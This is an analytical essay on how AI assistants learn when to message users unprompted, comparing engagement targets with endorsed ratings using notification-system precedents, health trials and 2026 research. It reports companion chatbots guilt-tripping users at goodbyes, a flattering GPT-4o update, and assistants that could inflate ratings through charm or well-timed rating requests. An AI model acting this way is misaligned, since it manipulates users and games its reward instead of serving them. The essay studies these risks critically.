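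The GPT-4o update affected how ChatGPT answered people, not how often it wrote to them first. Using the same ratings to teach an assistant when to write first would create a further problem, because users can rate a message but not a silence. If silence counts as zero and unprompted messages have even a slightly positive average rating, the system gets more reward for sending a message than for staying silent. Twitter's engineers had the same problem with notification opens. Developers could instead ask people at the end of a week whether the assistant had written too often, and reduce the reward if it had.

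### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, so their makers have an especially strong interest in keeping a conversation going. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 user farewells across six popular apps and found that the chatbot responded to roughly four in ten with emotional manipulation. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving. Others hinted at something interesting that the user would miss, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

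In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, a chatbot used these tactics on some participants but not on others. The most effective tactic increased people's activity after they said goodbye, such as sending messages, by up to 14 times. People normally write very little after saying goodbye, so 14 times as much can still be a short exchange. Participants stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment.

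Of the chatbot studies here, this one most clearly separates engagement from endorsement. If someone writes three more messages to object to being made to feel guilty, a log shows a longer conversation. An assistant that learned from such logs would tend to repeat the message that caused the argument.

However, the audit doesn't show why the apps behave this way. A company may have trained its chatbot to prolong sessions, or instructed it to keep people talking. The model may also have picked up clingy farewells from fiction and online conversations. One of the six apps, a wellness companion called Flourish, showed no manipulation, so a company can evidently build a companion that lets people leave.

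Replying to a goodbye also differs from starting a conversation, because the user is already there and the manipulation only delays their exit. But a similar message sent after the user has left, such as "I was hoping you'd tell me how it went," could bring them back through guilt or curiosity. Project Omni's limit of one unanswered message would have prevented a chatbot from sending several of these in a row, but the first could still have been manipulative.

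The researchers also found that participants who recognized a reply as manipulative were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticize it to others, especially when the chatbot sounded needy or controlling. This supports the argument that annoying users also hurts the company to some extent, though perhaps only after a delay.

### Reminders that people value

Some people like hearing from an assistant. In Tom's Guide's *I used Meta Muse to automate 10 tasks*, a reviewer had Muse send him a weekday briefing on the weather, his calendar and the news, and a weekly list of new games and books. It also alerted him when a wrestling Blu-ray he wanted was on sale for under $20. Every night it asked what he had finished and helped him choose three priorities for the next day, which he says helped him wind down.

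He got each of these messages without making a new request, but he had asked for them in advance and set most of the times himself. The endorsed rate for such messages is easy to find because it is the number he asked for.

Wallpaper*'s *Extended musings on Meta Muse* describes a worse experience. After the writer gave Muse access to his inbox, Muse decided what was important and sent him many notifications about emails he would otherwise have ignored or deleted. Two reviewers can't tell us what most users think, and these two also differed in how much they wanted an assistant. But the contrast matches what students who tried Pulse before its release told OpenAI, which was that they found it more useful once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see.

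Waiting for instructions has a drawback too. A chat window gives little indication of what an assistant can do, so people may never ask for something that would help them. The Tom's Guide reviewer got around this by asking Muse for 10 things it could automate. Its first ideas needed access to his Gmail, which he declined to give, but he liked many of the rest. He learned what Muse could do by asking one question, so it didn't have to interrupt him. People who wouldn't think to ask might benefit from an occasional unprompted suggestion.

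The case for speaking first is strongest when the user couldn't have known to ask. Someone who bought a television three weeks ago has no reason to keep checking its price. If a dot's message has a 1 in 10 chance of leading to a $300 refund, it is worth $30 on average, and most people would accept a few seconds of distraction for that. An assistant that avoided all unrequested messages would miss this and fall short of the endorsed rate. An engagement metric wouldn't reflect the refund's value either, because "yes, go ahead" counts as one short reply, the same as an answer to "How's your day going?"

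Suggestions about what an assistant can do are different because they stop being useful once the user knows about the features. If there are 12 features a user would like to know about and the assistant mentions one every other day, it covers them all in 24 days. After that, the endorsed rate for such suggestions is close to zero until the company adds something new. A system that learns from replies may continue anyway, particularly if the user answers out of politeness. A developer who wanted to help users discover features would stop suggesting a feature once the user had tried it or turned it down, and would expect the number of suggestions to fall over the first few months.

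## Testing whether the precedent holds for assistants

Meta and OpenAI have published little about how they tune Muse and dots, so any forecast of how often these assistants will interrupt people has to rely on evidence from notification systems. That evidence is a good guide only where the two kinds of system are alike.

### What assistants and notification systems share

Notification systems and AI assistants both have to decide repeatedly whether to send a message or wait. Tang, Cao and colleagues point out in *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) that an assistant that stays silent now can still speak later, when it knows more. It should therefore weigh speaking now against waiting, as LinkedIn's system does with queued notifications.

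Notification systems and assistants both log responses much more easily than harms such as a lost train of thought. Tang and colleagues describe a related problem, *selective feedback*. An assistant's log shows when a user rejected a poor suggestion, but not whether the user needed help when the assistant stayed silent. An assistant trained on acceptances may therefore favor moments when people say yes easily and overlook people who would benefit more. Notification logs have the same gap, which is partly why engineers at LinkedIn and Instagram made some sending decisions at random.

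### Four differences

An assistant writes its own messages, which on balance raises the risk of over-interrupting. Duolingo's bandit can only choose among texts that staff have written, and Facebook needs an event, such as a group to recommend, before it can notify anyone. A language model can find something to say at any moment and word it to suit the person. If the developer rewards replies, training could favor messages that get them through guilt or curiosity, as the companion apps' farewells did. An assistant could also combine six updates into one message, but a reward based on replies would discourage that.

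An assistant also knows far more about the user. LinkedIn's system uses signals such as the badge count and the time of the user's last visit, while a dot connected to a calendar can tell that the user is in a meeting. It could use this knowledge to stay quiet, or to write when she is least able to resist, as in the hypothetical note about nudges after 10 p.m. in Muse's instructions. That knowledge therefore lowers the risk if the developer's target accounts for the harm interruptions do, and raises it if the target counts only replies.

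Mistakes do more harm in some of the new places where assistants can speak. OpenAI plans to let dots flag issues during meetings. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), which tests AI systems in group chats, notes that speaking up in a group draws several people's attention at once.

The best reason to expect fewer interruptions is that an assistant can finish a task without the user opening an app. Instagram needs people to open the app to see a story, but a dot can request a refund after a single approval. OpenAI also says that dots have become less likely to ask for permission the user has already given, though it doesn't say by how much. The ability to work without visits lowers the risk only if the developer's metrics reflect it. A dot that handles ten errands and reports once may produce one visit, while a dot that asks a question about each errand may produce ten, so a metric that counts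 visits would favor the dot that interrupts more.

The way a company charges for its assistant can raise or lower the risk. A flat subscription weakens the link between extra messages and revenue, so the risk is probably lower than on a social app. However, people cancel subscriptions they forget about. Siegler (2026) argues in *Profoundly Proactive* that unprompted nudges keep people using an assistant after they have tried their first idea, though too many could make them switch it off. Metered billing raises the risk because a company that charges by the task earns more when its assistant finds extra tasks.

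### Targets that could replace engagement

A developer could train an assistant on *predicted survey ratings*. Some users rate its messages, a model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer uses the predictions as the reward for everyone else. Facebook's notification team recommended something similar. *Proactive Agent*, a paper on AI systems that propose tasks, describes a similar method in which people labeled each proposed task as accepted or rejected and a reward model learned to imitate their judgments. A few thousand labels can then guide millions of decisions. But ratings of single messages don't show when users are getting too many messages, which was also true at Facebook.

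A *later judgment* covers the interruption as well as the message. The next morning, the assistant might ask, "Were you glad I brought this up when I did?" By then the user knows whether the message kept her up too late. But she also knows how things turned out, which can distort her answer. For example, she may say no to a sensible storm warning because the storm missed her town.

Counting completed tasks would give an assistant credit for a refund that needed no visit, but the assistant could then raise its score by starting tasks nobody needed or splitting one task into five. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), a paper on training assistants with simulated users, argues that task completion isn't enough because an assistant also has to choose an appropriate moment to step in.

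The fourth option is to put an *explicit price on interruption*. Tang and colleagues' formula is roughly:

value of speaking = benefit to the task + β × lasting benefit the user endorses − λ × interruption − other costs

Here β and λ are weights that the developer sets, and the other harms include needless questions, mistakes and lost privacy. The developer can instead limit interruptions, which implies a weight for each one, much as LinkedIn's limit on sends implied a threshold for sending. Tang and colleagues don't let the assistant take an action the user hasn't authorized, however large the benefit.

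In a simple version, a welcome message is worth b to the user and an unwelcome one costs her c. If p is the chance that she will welcome the message, the assistant should speak when:

p > c/(b + c)

If an unwelcome message does as much harm as a welcome one does good, the assistant needs to be more than 50% sure that a message will be welcome before sending it. If an unwelcome message does three times as much harm, the assistant needs to be more than 75% sure. The user could set this ratio herself and raise it when she is driving or working to a deadline.

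### Ranking tweets by what people say they want

The best evidence on what happens when a company optimizes for stated preferences instead of engagement comes from social media feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

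Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated the political tweets that the ranking chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each person rated highest. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement timeline, and less hostility between political groups, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties between equally rated tweets in favor of the less hostile ones reduced hostility a lot without giving people more tweets from their own side.

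An assistant trained on stated preferences could have a similar fault. People may give low ratings to messages about overspending or an overdue dental appointment, and the assistant would learn to stop sending them. Some users would be glad, but others would wish the messages had continued.

The study is limited because each person had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, and may have grown tired of rating them. It also concerns what to show people, not how often to interrupt them. But *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of 715 American users, also treats engagement as at best an indirect sign of the values people say they hold.

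### Randomizing each prompt

Health researchers have a good method for measuring what a prompt achieves, called a *micro-randomized trial*. They randomly decide whether to prompt someone at each opportunity, instead of assigning each person to one policy for the whole study. Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, tested an app called HeartSteps this way with 44 adults over six weeks.

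Up to five times a day, at times the user had chosen, the HeartSteps app randomized whether to send a suggestion. Any suggestion it sent was, at random, either to take a walk or to break up sitting. The researchers counted the person's steps over the next 30 minutes. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, which reanalyzes the data, reports that the chosen times were about two and a half hours apart. The app sent nothing if the person was unavailable, for example because they were already walking.

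Each of the 44 people had up to five opportunities a day for 42 days, which gives up to 210 per person and 9,240 in total. The researchers could compare the same person with and without a suggestion many times, so even a small trial could detect a modest effect. Without a suggestion, people took an average of 253 steps in the half hour.

| Suggestion | Added steps, six-week average | Added steps at the start |
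|---|---|---|
| Either type | 35 (14%) | 167 (66%) |
| Walking | 59 (24%) | 271 (107%) |
| Breaking up sitting | No detectable effect | Not reported separately |

The average for both types together just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but the result for walking suggestions passed it. The effect also faded, so a trial that stopped after the first few days would have made suggestions look almost five times as effective as they were over six weeks. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, the plan for a later trial, reports that the effect of motivational texts on students' steps also faded over six weeks.

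As the effect fades, each suggestion adds fewer steps but may interrupt the person just as much, so a suggestion that was worth sending in the first week may not be worth sending in the sixth. A reward based only on steps would not reflect this, because any added steps would still count in favor of sending.

Developers could run a similar trial on an assistant by randomly holding back some of the messages it was about to send, except urgent ones such as fraud alerts. In the evening, the assistant could list the held messages and ask which ones the user would have wanted at the time. This would help fill the gap that selective feedback leaves, though users would have one extra question to answer each day.

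### Why assistants have no step count

HeartSteps has an outcome that researchers can measure within half an hour and that its users presumably care about. *When Should the Agent Speak?*, An's survey of always-on assistants such as smart glasses, argues that general-purpose assistants have no comparable outcome. Developers therefore have no shared, validated reward for training them with reinforcement learning.

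An assistant might flag a software bug, suggest a recipe and remind someone to call her mother. Flagging the bug can save hours of work, the recipe can make dinner nicer, and the call matters in a way that neither time nor money captures well. Replies appeal to developers as a measure in large part because users can reply to all three messages.

According to An's survey, research from 1999 to 2017 carefully worked out how much interruptions burden people, but the systems of that period could do little for them. Newer assistants are capable, but their designers have rediscovered that burden only in pieces, such as through penalties for false alarms. The survey proposes a benchmark with an explicit term for the burden. In an automated check on 131.5 hours of seeded labels, the benchmark's scores distinguished between reference policies, but this doesn't establish that the scores match what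 users want.

### Systems that learn when to speak

In 2026, several teams trained assistants to learn when to speak up, each with its own reward. Coco, which watches a person's computer screen and offers help, is the closest of these to a commercial assistant. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) count a suggestion as a success if the user engages with it and a failure if the user rejects it.

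This is close to training on engagement, yet the authors worry that Coco would say too little. When the user rejects a suggestion, the system learns that it should have stayed silent, but it gets no feedback when it stays silent and should have spoken. Twitter's engineers worried that a policy that counts only immediate opens would send too many notifications. Training on the same kind of log can therefore make a system speak up more or less often, depending on how the developer treats rejections and silence.

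To correct for this, Coco also looks back for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating an operation or asking an AI soon afterward. On a benchmark with four simulated users, the best version based on the smallest model caught 49% of the moments that called for help, up from 17%. But its false-alarm rate rose from about 5% to 25%, and roughly half of its offers were still unwanted. The gains were large for a simulated user who was eager for help, but there were none for one who wanted help only when stuck.

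Ten people then used Coco for a week. The researchers scored it on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards catching real needs without making unwanted offers, and its average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. They counted a missed need only when someone asked Coco for help, so the scores are probably too high. People also rated suggestions at the time with a thumbs up or down, and one week is too short to see whether they would tire of the suggestions.

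*Pulse* (the 2026 research paper, not OpenAI's daily briefing of the same name) directly tests a penalty for wrong interruptions. Its system can interrupt a task when the task seems to conflict with something it remembers about the user. The paper compares a version trained with a reward of 0 for a wrong interruption to one trained with a reward of −1. The last two columns below are calculated from the published totals and success rates.

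| Version | Interruptions | Success rate | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 494 | 75.1% | 371 | 123 |
| Reward of 0 when wrong | 557 | 68.4% | 381 | 176 |
| Reward of −1 when wrong | 346 | 81.2% | 281 | 65 |

Without a penalty for wrong interruptions, the system interrupted more often than before and was wrong more often. The penalty removed 111 wrong interruptions but also 100 correct ones. Scores on both task benchmarks still rose, so the penalty seems to have been worthwhile here. With a large enough penalty, though, an assistant would leave out too much that users want to hear.

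Penalizing false interruptions doesn't guarantee that an assistant will make fewer of them. *When2Speak* (2026), a study of AI in group conversations, also used such a penalty. Its reinforcement learning cut missed opportunities from 52% to about 20%, but false interruptions rose from 4% to about 21%. Suppose that the system should speak at 100 of 1,000 moments and that the false-interruption rate applies to the other 900. After training, it would speak correctly about 80 times instead of 48, but interrupt wrongly about 190 times instead of 40. Because the system should stay silent most of the time, even a modest error rate can produce many unwanted messages.

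*PRISM* separates the decision to intervene from the choice of what to say, so a developer can make the assistant quieter without changing its answers. *PRISM* reduced false alarms on a public benchmark by about 23% compared with strong baselines.

These scores are only as reliable as their labels. The labels in Coco's benchmark came from an AI model playing each user, and *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) uses automated labels to train assistants that schedule tasks. *When Should AI Chime In?* is better suited to the question of endorsement. It keeps the AI's contribution the same, varies when it arrives, and compares the timing with the judgments of people in the chat.

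### An audit of 1,000 moments

Suppose a developer compares two training targets by testing two policies on the same 1,000 moments when an assistant could speak. One policy learned from replies, and the other learned from users' later judgments of whether they had welcomed each interruption.

| | Trained on replies | Trained on later judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Times it speaks | 400 | 220 |
| Replies | 240 | 140 |
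| Welcome messages | 150 | 165 |
| Unwelcome messages | 250 | 55 |
| Welcome minus unwelcome | −100 | +110 |

The policy trained on replies got 100 more replies than the other policy, so a company that counted replies would release it. But only 150 of its messages were welcome, so at least 90 of the replies it got were to unwelcome messages. With the other policy, at least 25 welcome messages got no reply, perhaps because the user read them and had nothing to add.

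Reply *rates* would give the opposite result, as open rates did in Twitter's experiment. Users answered 60% of the messages from the policy trained on replies and 64% of those from the other policy.

Here the policy trained on later judgments sends more welcome messages and fewer unwelcome ones, so it is better however much weight the developer gives to an interruption. Real results may not favor one policy on both counts. If users had welcomed 200 of the 400 messages, the policy trained on replies would send 35 more welcome messages than the other policy, but also 145 more unwelcome ones. It would then be better only for someone who minds an unwelcome message less than about a quarter as much as she values a welcome one.

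The audit also needs to cover the moments when the assistant stayed silent. Suppose users would have welcomed a message at 200 of the 1,000 moments. The policy trained on replies then speaks at twice this endorsed rate but misses 50 of the right moments, while the other policy speaks slightly too often and misses 35.

### How ratings can mislead

Ratings can be biased even if nobody tries to influence them. Suppose an assistant sends 1,000 messages and users welcome 300 of them. If 20% of pleased users leave a rating but only 5% of annoyed users do, the developer gets 60 positive ratings and 35 negative ones. Approval appears to be 63% when it is really 30%. Asking about a random sample of messages helps, but only if annoyed users answer too.

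Training on ratings can make this worse. An assistant can raise its score by being charming, by asking for a rating right after getting someone a refund, or by telling people that it worked hard for them. Flattery was similarly part of what went wrong with the GPT-4o update. Training can also lead the assistant to favor messages whose ratings the model overestimates, the same kind of error that made LinkedIn's system send too many notifications.

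A developer can reduce these problems by using one set of ratings to train the assistant and a separate set to evaluate it. People outside the product team could write the evaluation questions and choose at random which messages to ask about. If approval rises in the training ratings but not in the evaluation ratings, the assistant has probably learned to score well on the training survey without getting better at deciding when to speak up.

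### Why the test needs a long holdout

The audit's result could also change over time, because many of an assistant's early suggestions are about features the user hasn't tried. Suppose that in the first month people welcome 75% of the 220 messages from the policy trained on later judgments, which gives the score of +110. If they welcome only 45% six months later and the assistant sends just as many, the score falls to −22.

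Randomly holding back single messages mostly captures short-term effects, as Instagram's dropped digests did. To learn what a quieter assistant would be like, the developer has to give one to a randomly chosen group for months. Another group could get only the messages they had asked for.

*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long successor to HeartSteps that randomizes its suggestions throughout, which is a good way to follow how the effect of each prompt changes. But everyone in the trial uses the app, so there is no comparison group without it. A developer with millions of users could randomize individual messages within groups that receive different numbers of messages overall, and also compare the groups.

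The survey should keep including people who turn the assistant off. If 300 out of 1,000 people switch it off because it interrupts them too often, and the remaining 700 like it, a survey of only current users will miss the problem.
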